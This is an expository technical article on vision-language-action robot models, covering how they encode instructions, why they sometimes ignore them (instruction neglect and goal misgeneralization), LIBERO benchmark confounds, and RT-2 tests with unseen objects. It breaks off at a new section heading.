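# Do robot models follow new instructions? Generalization and instruction neglect in vision-language-action models

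## How vision-language-action models turn an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Google DeepMind introduced the name in 2023, and most VLAs since then control arms that pick things up, put them down, pour, wipe or fold. A single VLA is meant to do many jobs, depending on the instruction, but it doesn't always follow the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA named π0.5 on twenty demonstrations of an arm picking up tape, and one demonstration each for the mustard and the Pringles in the same scene. When the instruction was "pick up the mustard", the arm took the tape in three of ten trials.

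Instruction neglect means carrying out a familiar task in a scene when the instruction asks for something else. In this case, the arm competently picked up the wrong object even though the word "mustard" was among the model's inputs. Whether the instruction works as a separate goal, which can be replaced without changing the robot's skills, depends a good deal on how the sentence enters the network and what the training measures.

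### Learning to imitate

A policy, written π(a | v, ℓ), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a, given the images v and the instruction ℓ. VLAs mostly learn their policy by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and motor commands, and an annotator labels the recording with a sentence. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which gave VLAs their name, used recordings that thirteen robots had gathered over seventeen months in an office kitchen. Each recording's label has a verb for the skill ("pick", "open") and one or more nouns for the objects ("7up can", "drawer").

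Training then adjusts the network until it gives high probability to whatever the person did next. Roboticists call this basic method behavioural cloning. For *π0.7*, a 2026 model from the company Physical Intelligence, Ai, Amin and colleagues write the objective as maximizing the average of log π over the dataset, where π is the probability of the recorded movement given the recent observations and the prompt. The loss compares predicted movement with recorded movement. It has no term for finishing the task or obeying the instruction, so a prediction based entirely on the images can score as well as one that also uses the words.

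Robot recordings are scarce compared with web data, so developers start from a vision-language model, called the backbone, that another team has already trained on web images and text for tasks such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them. RT-2 used two backbones, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, in versions of up to 55 billion parameters. Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, uses the much smaller 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, and π0.7 uses a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. A backbone can usually recognize mustard in a picture, but it has never produced a motor command. VLA developers are betting that its knowledge of words and pictures will carry over when it is trained to control a robot.

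### Actions as tokens, actions as flow

Language models output tokens, the units into which they split text, and the simplest way to make one move a robot is to write movements as text. Brohan and colleagues describe each action with eight numbers: a flag that ends the episode, three for changes in the gripper's position, three for changes in its rotation, and one for how far it opens. They divide the range of each continuous dimension into 256 equal bins and replace each value with its bin number. Their example of an action string, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has one number fewer than their format requires. If a dimension's range is symmetric around zero, 128 means almost no movement along it.

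The instruction is inserted into a question, "what action should the robot take to…", and the model answers with the string of numbers. PaLI-X already has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, but PaLM-E does not, so the team overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. During control, the software allows only valid action tokens as output, and the network picks them one at a time, based on the images, the instruction and the numbers already chosen. This is slow, and the 55-billion-parameter RT-2, running on a cloud server, produces only one to three actions a second. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a later method, FAST, compresses sequences of actions so they take fewer decoding steps.

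The π0 family takes another route. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attached a second, smaller network to the backbone, the action expert, with about 300 million parameters against the backbone's 3 billion. It generates continuous movements, fifty time steps at once, by a method called flow matching. Take a recorded chunk of movement, x₁, and a chunk of the same shape filled with random noise, x₀. Blend the two in proportion t, so that t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the recorded movement. The straight path from the noise to the movement has a constant direction, x₁ − x₀, which is the velocity. The action expert receives the blend, the value of t, and o, the backbone's encoding of the images and the instruction, and training pushes its output v_θ towards that velocity. With the blend written out, the loss that Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand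 Instructions?*, give for this method is

L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ((1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

where E averages over recorded chunks, noise samples and values of t. Many different recorded movements could lie behind the same noisy blend, so the best the expert can do is to output the average direction towards those that fit o. An instruction earns its keep here only if it narrows that set beyond what the images have already done. Black and colleagues expect the narrowing to be severe: a robot's observation (they count the command as part of it) should constrain the possible actions far more than a caption constrains the possible pictures. Partly for that reason they train more often on very noisy blends, where the expert has little but the observation to go on.

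To act, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity in ten small steps to produce a smooth chunk of movement. Unlike plain averaging, flow matching can represent several distinct movements as separate possibilities. With tape and mustard on the table, it can put some probability on reaching for each and little on a useless reach between them. On its 50-hertz robots, π0 carries out half of each chunk before computing a new one. It therefore receives the instruction again, with new images, every half second, so it cannot neglect the instruction because of fading memory.

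Some VLAs use neither method. OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model common in simulation studies, directly predicts all the numbers in a chunk of actions and is trained to minimize the absolute error.

### Where the instruction enters

An encoder turns each camera image into a row of tokens, one for each patch, in the same vector space as the tokens of the instruction. Fang and colleagues report that there are usually dozens of language tokens and hundreds or thousands of visual ones, and they see a risk that the text gets marginalized. The ratio alone proves little, though, because these networks combine tokens by attention. Attention updates each token with information from others, using weights that depend on training. A network can learn to give one noun more weight than a thousand patches of table, but its training may not encourage this.

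The way the instruction reaches the movement differs from model to model. In π0, the tokens form three blocks: images and instruction together, then the robot's joint positions, then the noisy actions. Each token can attend to all tokens in its own block and in earlier blocks, but not to those in later ones. The action tokens can therefore get the word "mustard" directly from the instruction, or indirectly from the image tokens, which have attended to the instruction and may carry some information about it. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, π0.5 works in a similar way, with the action expert and the backbone sharing attention layer by layer. In π0.7, the text comes after the images and the image tokens cannot attend to it, so they cannot pass information about the instruction to the action tokens.

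GR00T N1.7, a VLA from the chip maker NVIDIA, separates its two parts more. The backbone first encodes the images and the instruction. A separate 32-layer action module then alternates between cross-attention layers, where its tokens attend to the backbone's encoding, and layers where the action tokens attend only to one another. By default, a mask lets the action module attend to language tokens only at every fourth layer.

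Wulff and Cangelosi point out that neither π0.5 nor GR00T N1.7 has a dedicated component for linking a word to the thing it names. That link has to come from the backbone's pretraining and any later training. These networks also have no dedicated place for a goal, and they treat the instruction as the same kind of input as the images.

π0.7 takes a prompt with several parts instead of a single sentence. Ai and colleagues give a sample prompt with an overall task ("peel vegetables"), a current subtask ("pick up the peeler"), a target length for the episode, a quality score and a flag for mistakes. The prompt can also include subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. Training randomly drops parts of the prompt so that the robot can run with whichever parts an operator supplies.

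### Broad training, then narrow training

A VLA usually goes through three rounds of training. The first trains the backbone on web data. In the second, developers train the model on as much varied robot data as they can get. For π0, this was about 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings, covering 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, plus public datasets. The data had labels for both whole tasks and segments of about two seconds. The third round fine-tunes the model on a small set of demonstrations for the job at hand. Black and colleagues used around five hours of data for their simplest jobs and a hundred or more for the hardest. The three-object scene with the tape had 22 demonstrations in all.

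Black and colleagues divide the training this way because broad data of mixed quality includes mistakes and recoveries that polished demonstrations leave out, while polished data teaches fluent execution. This division can weaken instruction following. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that operators typically collect robot data by repeating one task in one fixed scene, and that fine-tuning on such narrow data can make the backbone lose general abilities, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

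Developers have known from the start that training on robot data can erode what the backbone knows about words and pictures. RT-2's training mixed web data with the robot data throughout, which Brohan and colleagues call co-fine-tuning. In π0.7, the action expert attends to everything in the backbone, but its training signal does not flow back into the backbone, which learns about movement from compressed FAST tokens instead. Both measures protect the backbone's knowledge, but they do not by themselves make the movement depend on the instruction.

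### Four kinds of new instruction

When developers write that a robot "generalizes to new instructions", they may mean any of four rather different things.

The instruction may name an object that appeared in no demonstration, such as a Rubik's Cube. The backbone has probably been trained on web images of the cube, and if the grasp resembles familiar grasps, little else about the task is new. A new verb or motion is harder. The backbone may have learned what "peel" means, but web pages contain no motor commands, so the movement has to come from the robot data or from some recombination of movements there. Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that RT-2's physical skills stay within the range of skills in its robot data, however widely the model can apply them.

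New wording changes the sentence but not the task. Ai and colleagues use "pick up an object I would use to eat soup" where a training label would more likely have named the spoon. The last kind is a new instruction–scene pairing, in which the sentence and the scene may each be familiar but nobody demonstrated that sentence in that scene. Fang and colleagues call an instruction counterfactual if it asks for a task that is feasible in the scene but not well covered by the demonstrations. They are right to separate this from rewording, because a robot can cope with every paraphrase of "pick up the tape" and still be unable to do anything else on that table.

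Of the four, a new pairing is the best test of whether the goal is separable. In its pure form it needs no new concept or movement, so a failure has few other explanations. Pure cases are uncommon, though. The mustard had one demonstration, so the pairing was scarce rather than new, and a mustard bottle needs a somewhat different grasp from a roll of tape. If an experimenter asks for a Rubik's Cube on a table where all the demonstrations were of a cup, the noun and the pairing are both new, and a robot that reaches for the cup may have failed at either.

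Researchers also define "task" differently. Many count "pick up the cup" and "pick up the plate" as two tasks, while Black and colleagues count clearing a whole table of dishes, cutlery and rubbish as one. One laboratory may therefore report a new task where another would say that only the noun in the instruction has changed.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence about instruction neglect comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study robots that learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each of its 130 tasks has an instruction, fifty demonstrations by human operators, and a goal that the simulator can check, such as "the drawer is open and the bowl is in it". VLA researchers mostly use forty of the tasks, in four suites of ten, which *DIVA* (2026) describes as the standard protocol.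 The fourth suite, Long, comes from a larger collection of a hundred mixed tasks.

| Suite | Same in all ten tasks | Changes between tasks | Do the images give the task away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The objects and the goal: put a bowl on a plate | The starting layout, and so which of two identical bowls is the right one | Yes, each layout goes with one task |
| Object | The action: put an item in a basket | The item, and the other objects around it | Yes, each target has its own companions |
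| Goal | The objects and their layout | What the robot should do with them | No, one scene serves all ten tasks |
| Long | Several steps in sequence | Objects, layout and steps | Nearly always, since each scene goes with one task |

Instructions in the Spatial suite specify which of two identical bowls to pick up, but a network can learn this without the instruction. Each task has its own starting layout, and a network that has seen fifty demonstrations with that layout can learn which bowl to take from the layout alone. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the instruction in this suite redundant by construction. The Object suite has the same weakness. Its instructions differ only in the object they name, as in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" and "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", which appear in the task list in *TGRPO* (2025). Each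 target comes with its own set of distractors, so a model can identify the target from the distractors. The Goal suite has no such cue. In an example from Lian and colleagues, the same scene with a bowl, stove and drawer can be paired with "put bowl in drawer" or "put bowl on stove", and the starting image doesn't show which is wanted.

The ordinary version of the benchmark tests models on the same tasks they were trained on. A successor, LIBERO-PRO, changes one thing at a time, and *CounterAlign* (2026) uses four of its changes: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, and the task itself. Rewording the instruction corresponds to new wording as defined above, and changing the task comes closest to a new pairing. Changing the positions tests vision and motor control more than language, so a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

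A policy with no access to the instruction could still average 77.5 percent over the four original suites. If it had learned perfectly which task goes with which scene, it would complete every task in Spatial, Object and Long. In Goal, it would be right a tenth of the time if it always carried out the same one of the ten tasks.

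## What demonstrations can and cannot teach a robot about instructions

Since a policy can complete most of LIBERO without the instruction, a high score there cannot show whether an operator could give the robot a different goal. A robot's goal is separable if an operator can change it while leaving the robot's perception and skill intact, so that the robot pursues the new goal competently. For example, a driver can enter a new address in a car's navigation system and get a new route without changing the map or the routing program.

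Competence matters in this definition because a robot that fumbles the bowl may have the right goal and only lack the skill to reach it. A robot that smoothly picks up the mug when the instruction names the bowl is skilled but has the wrong goal.

### Three readings of one robot

Suppose a robot is trained on two scenes, each with a mug and a bowl on a table, but with different backgrounds and object positions. In scene 1 people demonstrated only "pick up the mug", and in scene 2 only "pick up the bowl". After training, the robot does both tasks without a mistake. Someone then puts it in front of scene 1 and types "pick up the bowl". The robot will pick up the bowl if it learned to follow the instruction, but it will pick up the mug if it learned only which object to pick up in each scene.

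| Reading | What the policy has learned | "Pick up the bowl" in scene 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-only habit | Scene 1 goes with the mug movement, scene 2 with the bowl movement | It picks up the mug |
| Task selector | The word "bowl" goes with the movement from scene 2 | It reaches for the spot where the bowl stood in scene 2 |
| Separable goal | The instruction names the object to find and grasp | It finds the bowl in scene 1 and picks it up |

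All three policies reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, so they can't be distinguished by training loss. Ordinary tests don't distinguish them either, because the instruction is always to get the mug in scene 1 and the bowl in scene 2. The new pairing is informative only if the bowl's position differs between the two scenes. If the position is the same, a task selector succeeds by luck.

A task selector can still be useful. It may have thousands of behaviours and adjust its reach for small shifts in an object's position, and a factory with a fixed list of jobs may need nothing more. But it cannot produce new behaviour from a new instruction, which is what VLA developers advertise.

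Real models show all three patterns. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, asked for a different object in each unchanged scene, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location used in the scene's original task, as a vision-only habit predicts. π0 and π0-FAST acted as task selectors, going to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene, even though it now stood somewhere else. π0.5 did the same in most episodes.

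In another test, the team swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's original position, while π0.5 reached the object in its new position in 42 of 200 episodes. A model can therefore act mostly as a selector but sometimes locate the requested object.

A test that measures only whether the instruction changes the robot's behaviour will also pass selectors, models that use words merely to choose among trained movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task that recombines positions (top, bottom) and colours (red, blue) into new instruction–scene pairings, using only familiar movements. The models' choices differed consistently from the 50 percent expected from random guessing,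 so the words affected their behaviour. In one failure, however, the word "red" triggered a downward movement from training without being linked to anything in the scene.

### Goals as inputs, and goals that generalize wrongly

Engineers gave learned controllers goals as input well before VLAs existed. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) gave a self-driving car commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". Earlier cars that learned by imitation could stay on a road, but the camera image doesn't determine the right action at a junction, because human drivers turn left, turn right or go straight depending on where they are going. The researchers list as precursors robot controllers with adjustable goals and a framework by Schaul and colleagues for reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which a single value function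 covers many states and goals.

Codevilla and colleagues compared two ways of building the command into the network. One feeds it in alongside the image, as VLAs do with a sentence, but the team notes that the network "is not forced to take the commands into account". *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) reports that networks of this kind often ignored the command at test time.

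The other design has a separate set of output layers for each command, and the command switches between them. This rules out simple neglect, but the network can only select from a fixed list of tasks, because commands outside the list have no output layers. VLAs went back to using the command as an ordinary input, so an operator can type any sentence, but the network can again ignore it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation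 but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning, so it can be applied to robots that learn by imitation. The definition starts from two settings of a network's parameters that perform equally well on the training data but differently on new data. Because the training data don't favor either setting, training can arrive at either one, depending on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random starting weights.

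Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they suggest counting it as capable if a little tuning would enable it to do the task. By that standard, a robot that takes the mug in scene 1 shows goal misgeneralization only if a few demonstrations would be enough to teach it to pick up the bowl there. Otherwise, it may simply be unable to grasp the bowl. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, so it applies to a VLA whether or not robots have goals. A VLA is easier to test than the CoinRun agent in one respect, because an experimenter can change the intended goal by changing only the instruction.

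### How much an instruction can lower the loss

The standard explanation of instruction neglect is a short piece of probability theory. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, and Lian and colleagues both use it. Let p stand for frequencies in the demonstrations, and let π be the ideal policy, which matches the demonstrators exactly. For a given view v, the probability that a demonstration combines instruction ℓ with action a can be factored in two ways:

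π(a | v, ℓ) · p(ℓ | v) = p(a, ℓ | v) = p(ℓ | a, v) · p(a | v)

Dividing by p(ℓ | v) gives

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) · p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

The term p(a | v) is the vision-only prior, the distribution of actions predicted from the images alone. Conditioning on the instruction multiplies this prior by p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v), the probability of the instruction given the images and the action, divided by its probability given the images alone.

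Suppose half the demonstrations in a scene move towards the mug and half towards the bowl. A movement towards the mug then has a prior probability of 0.5. For the instruction "pick up the mug", p(ℓ | a, v) is 1 and p(ℓ | v) is 0.5, so the instruction doubles the probability of that movement to 1. In scene 1, where every demonstrator picked up the mug, p(ℓ | a, v) and p(ℓ | v) both equal 1, so the instruction does not change the probability.

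Training maximizes the average of log π, so the average improvement from using the instruction is the average logarithm of that factor:

E[log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)] = I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction given the images. The conditional mutual information I(ℓ; a | v) is the amount by which also knowing the movement reduces that uncertainty. The inequality holds because uncertainty over a list of possible instructions cannot be negative. All these quantities are in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

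The bound is easy to work out for a single scene if each demonstration counts as one choice between tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | Largest average gain from the instruction | Loss to a vision-only policy on each demonstration of a rarer task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 0 bits | none exist |
| 95 : 5 | 0.29 bits | 4.3 bits |
| 20 : 1 : 1 | 0.53 bits | 4.5 bits |
| 50 : 50 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The third row matches the proportions of the scene with the tape, the mustard and the Pringles. With k equally common tasks, the bound is log₂ k bits. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) points out that a model that ignores language can complete at most 1/k of the tasks in that case.

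The last column shows why a robot may still learn to follow instructions in a scene where one task dominates. At 95:5, the penalty for ignoring the instruction is almost zero on the common task but large on each rare one. The CoinRun agents pursued the coin far more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 percent of training levels. CoinRun has no instructions and uses a different training method, so the parallel is loose.

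A positive bound means that the loss rewards using the instruction, but not that a particular training run will learn to do so. In the maze experiment, an agent first learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. The cheese could then appear anywhere in a region around that corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Two rare demonstrations did not make the arm reliable in the tape scene either.

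In practice the gain is smaller than the table suggests, because training averages over every frame of a recording. Once the gripper is most of the way to the bowl, the images alone reveal the task. If a 50:50 scene is ambiguous only during the first tenth of each recording, the average gain per frame is at most a tenth of a bit. Xu and colleagues assume that such ambiguous frames are rare in robot datasets generally, so that H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε. It follows that

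L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε

where L_VLA is the lowest loss possible with images and instruction, and L_VA the lowest possible with images alone.

One proposed explanation for instruction neglect is modality imbalance. A demonstration of T frames supplies T images and T actions but only one sentence, so the language varies far less than the images and actions. This ratio alone seems harmless to prediction. If a scene's demonstrations are split evenly between two objects, even a thousand-frame recording has only one sentence, but at the start the model needs that sentence to predict which object the arm will move towards. Long recordings matter because most of their frames come after the arm has set off towards one object, when the images already show where it is going.

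Xu and colleagues conclude from the inequality that training ends in a vision-only policy, because such a policy is simpler. The inequality alone doesn't establish this, since the policy with the lowest loss still uses the instruction whenever it carries any information about the action. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a vision-only policy is simpler, which a pretrained backbone makes doubtful. If the backbone can already link the word "bowl" to a bowl in a picture, "reach for the named object" may be a simple rule too.

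A more basic limit is that the equation is undefined for an instruction that never occurs in a scene. "Pick up the bowl" never occurs in scene 1, so p(ℓ | v) is zero there, p(ℓ | a, v) is zero for every demonstrated action, and the equation divides zero by zero. The demonstrations are equally compatible with picking up the mug, picking up the bowl and standing still.

A vanishing bound means that these demonstrations give a model no reward for learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the images contain. Lian and colleagues write that it theoretically prevents the model from learning such a dependence, which is too strong, because a network may already have the dependence from pretraining or acquire it from other scenes where the instruction does matter.

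### Training a robot without instructions

Lian and colleagues also tested the argument directly. As groundwork for a new training objective, they compared a VLA trained with the instruction hidden throughout with one of the same architecture trained normally. Both models combine a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone with an action module in the style of NVIDIA's GR00T.

| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
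|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| Training loss on BridgeData V2 and Fractal | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| SimplerEnv, after that training | near 0% | 55.2% |

RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen benchmark, here with a humanoid robot that moves objects between trays, plates, drawers and cabinets. With 50 trials per task, chance alone could produce an overall gap of about three points. The average hides large differences between tasks. The model moved an object from a plate to a bowl in 60 percent of trials with instructions and 26 percent without them. But it put a bottle in a cabinet and closed the cabinet more often without instructions, in 70 percent of trials compared with 46 percent. We would not expect such differences if the instruction were essential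 in every task or useless in every task.

The LIBERO results match the theory closely. Hiding the instruction lowers the model's success rate by at most eight points on Spatial, Object and Long, but on Goal the rate falls to about 10 percent. The average across the four suites is then 71.4 percent, not far below the 77.5 percent possible without instructions.

These results don't show that a normally trained model ignores the instruction. The normal model could not score 97.4 percent on Goal without using the instruction, and the same network, trained on all four suites at once, also runs the Spatial and Object tasks. Testing whether it uses the instruction on those tasks too requires deleting or changing the instruction after normal training, as Fang and colleagues did.

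The third pilot used real-robot recordings. BridgeData V2 contains varied scenes, and Fractal is the data behind RT-1, Google's predecessor to RT-2. Lian and colleagues call the two training losses comparable and take this as a sign of vision shortcuts even in diverse data. But 0.13 is more than half as large again as 0.08, so the instruction was evidently helping. (These are flow-matching losses, so the gap cannot be converted into bits.)

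The paper treats the SimplerEnv result as its key evidence for the vision shortcut. SimplerEnv simulates similar tasks but looks visibly different from the recordings, and the model without instructions almost never succeeded there. This shows that what it had learned from images alone did not carry over to a new visual setting. The result is weak evidence about ordinary VLAs, though, because the normally trained model scored 55.2 percent in the same simulator. If that model had also learned to rely only on images, it should have failed as badly as the model without instructions.

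### Counting words in robot datasets

The theory depends on how well the images in real datasets predict the instruction. Researchers often cite a related figure instead, that fewer than 2 percent of the instructions are unique. Hou and Zhao offer it to explain why models learn to ignore language. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audited the text of several widely used datasets and is the source of the figure.

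| Dataset | Sentences counted | Different sentences | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 (0.02%) | 49 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 (1.4%) | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 (0.2%) | 74 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 (1.81%) | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 (1.72%) | 79 |

For comparison, about 80 percent of the sentences in ALFRED, a household dataset designed around language, are distinct. Wanna and colleagues print the entire RT-1 vocabulary in a short paragraph. Fewer than 1 percent of the commands in the datasets they studied contain negation, so the demonstrations give a robot almost no opportunity to learn what "not" means.

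The 2 percent figure is less serious than it sounds. LIBERO has fifty demonstrations per task, so its share of distinct sentences could not exceed 2 percent, however well they were written. For the real-robot datasets, the audit appears to have counted the instruction once per time step rather than once per episode. Lian and colleagues list 25,460 episodes for the Berkeley Bridge data in the same public collection, which would make the 864,000 sentences about 34 per episode. Counted by episode, 11,693 distinct sentences would be nearly half of the total. RT-1 is repetitive on either count, with 577 distinct sentences for the 79,499 episodes that Lian and colleagues list.

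Even a correct count of sentences would not measure H(ℓ | v), which depends on how sentences are paired with scenes. A dataset with only ten sentences could use all ten in every scene, which would make the instruction indispensable. If a dataset had a million sentences but each appeared in a different scene, the bound would be zero. Wanna and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the text and did not check how it corresponds to images or movements.

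Wanna and colleagues tabulated which verbs are paired with which objects. In RT-1, people often picked up the banana but never moved it near another object, and "knock" is used mostly with can-shaped objects. When one of these objects is clearly the target, the verb adds little information. The researchers suggest that a model trained on such pairings may eventually learn to ignore the command.

Large robot datasets may also encourage shortcuts because they merge recordings from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts to limited variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between sub-datasets. For example, if one laboratory always opens drawers against a white wall and another always stacks blocks on a wooden table, the background still identifies the task after their recordings are merged.

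Lian and colleagues tried to estimate H(ℓ | v) for LIBERO Goal. They measured how well their normally trained model predicted the instruction from the image and got an average loss of 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is too high to be a property of the dataset, because choosing among ten equally common instructions takes only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for the entire sentence. The estimate mainly reflects how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts text.

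### The same demonstrations, different robots

Models trained on the same demonstrations can neglect the instruction to very different degrees, as Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained several VLAs on two tasks at a time and paired each task with its own visual cue, so the cue fully revealed the instruction and the information bound was zero. Then they gave each instruction with the other task's cue.

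In LIBERO, the cue was the camera angle. In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, and the cue was the background color, brown or white. The shortcut rate in the table is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | LIBERO: shortcut rate | LIBERO: instructed task completed | RoboTwin: shortcut rate | RoboTwin: instructed task completed |
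|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| SmolVLA with an untrained action expert | 17% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the action expert had earlier training on robot data, and in RoboTwin that difference changed the shortcut rate from 0 to 100 percent. The backbone also mattered. Among the SmolVLA variants the team built for LIBERO, the one with PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, took the shortcut most often. A variant with Qwen2.5-VL also took it often, although that backbone had the best general benchmark scores of those tested, so using a generally stronger vision-language model does not reliably prevent the shortcut. *APT* (2026) also treats the action expert's starting state as central. It first trains the expert on images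 and movements alone, then adds the instruction.

SmolVLA never did the wrong task in the crossed LIBERO trials, but this is weak evidence that it follows instructions, because it completed the instructed task in only a tenth of them. The physical robot gives clearer evidence. It had to put a cup on a left or right target, and in the demonstrations a purple cup always went left and a green one right. With the colours crossed, SmolVLA completed the instructed task in 77.5 percent of trials and never took the shortcut of placing the cup by colour. With a blue towel added to the background as a second cue, it completed 47.5 percent and took the shortcut in 27.5 percent. The version with the older backbone took the shortcut every time. Each of these figures comes from a single trained model, but one success rate of 77.5 percent is enough to refute the claim that a zero bound forces a policy to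 neglect the instruction.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares three models on LIBERO's Object suite, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task. When a null prompt replaced the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96 percent of trials, π0.5 in 31.6 percent and SmolVLA in none. SmolVLA had evidently come to depend on the instruction even though the task did not require it.

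A model can depend on a sentence without using it to find an object. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, on tasks from the same suite, SmolVLA received a proper sentence naming a different object and still went to the location from the scene's original task. Its success with the coloured cups does not show that it has a separable goal either. The demonstrations included both "left" and "right", and the targets stayed in the same places, so a task selector that linked each word to one movement would also have succeeded.

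## Real-robot tests with new objects and new wording

Developers tested the best-known VLAs on physical robots with instructions that never occurred in the robot data, and reported success with many of these instructions. A model can do well on such tests and still take the tape when told to pick up the mustard, because a lot depends on what else is on the table. If a can stands there alone, a robot that grasps whatever is in front of it will pass "pick up the Pepsi can" without using the words. With three objects on the table, the same robot would be right about a third of the time. The cleanest test keeps the scene fixed and changes only the instruction, because a policy that relies on images alone cannot reliably pass both versions.

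### RT-2 and unseen objects

In 2023 Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials, mostly on a mobile robot arm, to compare two versions of RT-2 with other systems trained on the same robot data. One of these systems, RT-1, has 35 million parameters and no vision-language pretraining. Another, MOO, uses a separate vision-language model to find the named object and mark it with a coloured pixel in the camera image. A network like RT-1 then chooses the robot's actions from the marked image.

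The robot first attempted more than 200 tasks from its training, such as picking up objects, knocking them over and opening drawers. It then attempted more than 280 tasks with unseen objects, backgrounds or environments, with an easy and a hard set for each category. The hard objects included an egg separator, a chew toy and a wrist watch, and the hard environment was an office desk with monitors. The table gives success rates in percent.

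| Condition | RT-1 | MOO | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55B) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 92 | 75 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects, easy | 31 | 58 | 70 | 84 |
| Unseen objects, hard | 43 | 48 | 62 | 76 |
| Unseen backgrounds, easy | 71 | 38 | 96 | 75 |
| Unseen backgrounds, hard | 9 | 41 | 48 | 71 |
| Unseen environments, easy | 26 | 19 | 63 | 36 |
| Unseen environments, hard | 14 | 3 | 35 | 33 |
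| Average of the unseen conditions | 32 | 35 | 62 | 62 |

RT-2's success rate on unseen conditions was almost twice that of RT-1 and MOO, although RT-1 did just as well on the seen tasks. This average doesn't isolate instruction following, because a robot can fail a familiar instruction about a familiar object, such as "pick coke can" on an office desk, when the desk looks strange. The two rows for unseen objects are a better test of new nouns. In those rows, MOO came within 14 points of the PaLI-X version of RT-2, so a good part of the gain seems to come from knowing what the word refers to, which a separate component can also supply. Unlike RT-2, MOO also has a dedicated place for the goal, the marked pixel.

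It is harder to tell how many of these tasks a vision-only policy could have passed. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, describes a dozen tasks of this kind on the same type of robot. In "pick Pepsi can", the can is the only object on the platform, so the robot needs the instruction only to know whether to pick it up or, say, knock it over. In "pick banana", an apple and a Coke can stand beside the banana. Brohan and colleagues list commands that could share a scene, such as "pick pear", "pick coconut water" and "move pear near coconut water", but their scores do not separate scenes with one candidate from scenes with several.

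"Unseen" here means absent from the robot demonstrations. PaLM-E's original training data included robot images, used for planning questions, that can resemble the test scenes, but it did not include motor commands for these tasks.

### Symbols, sums and celebrities

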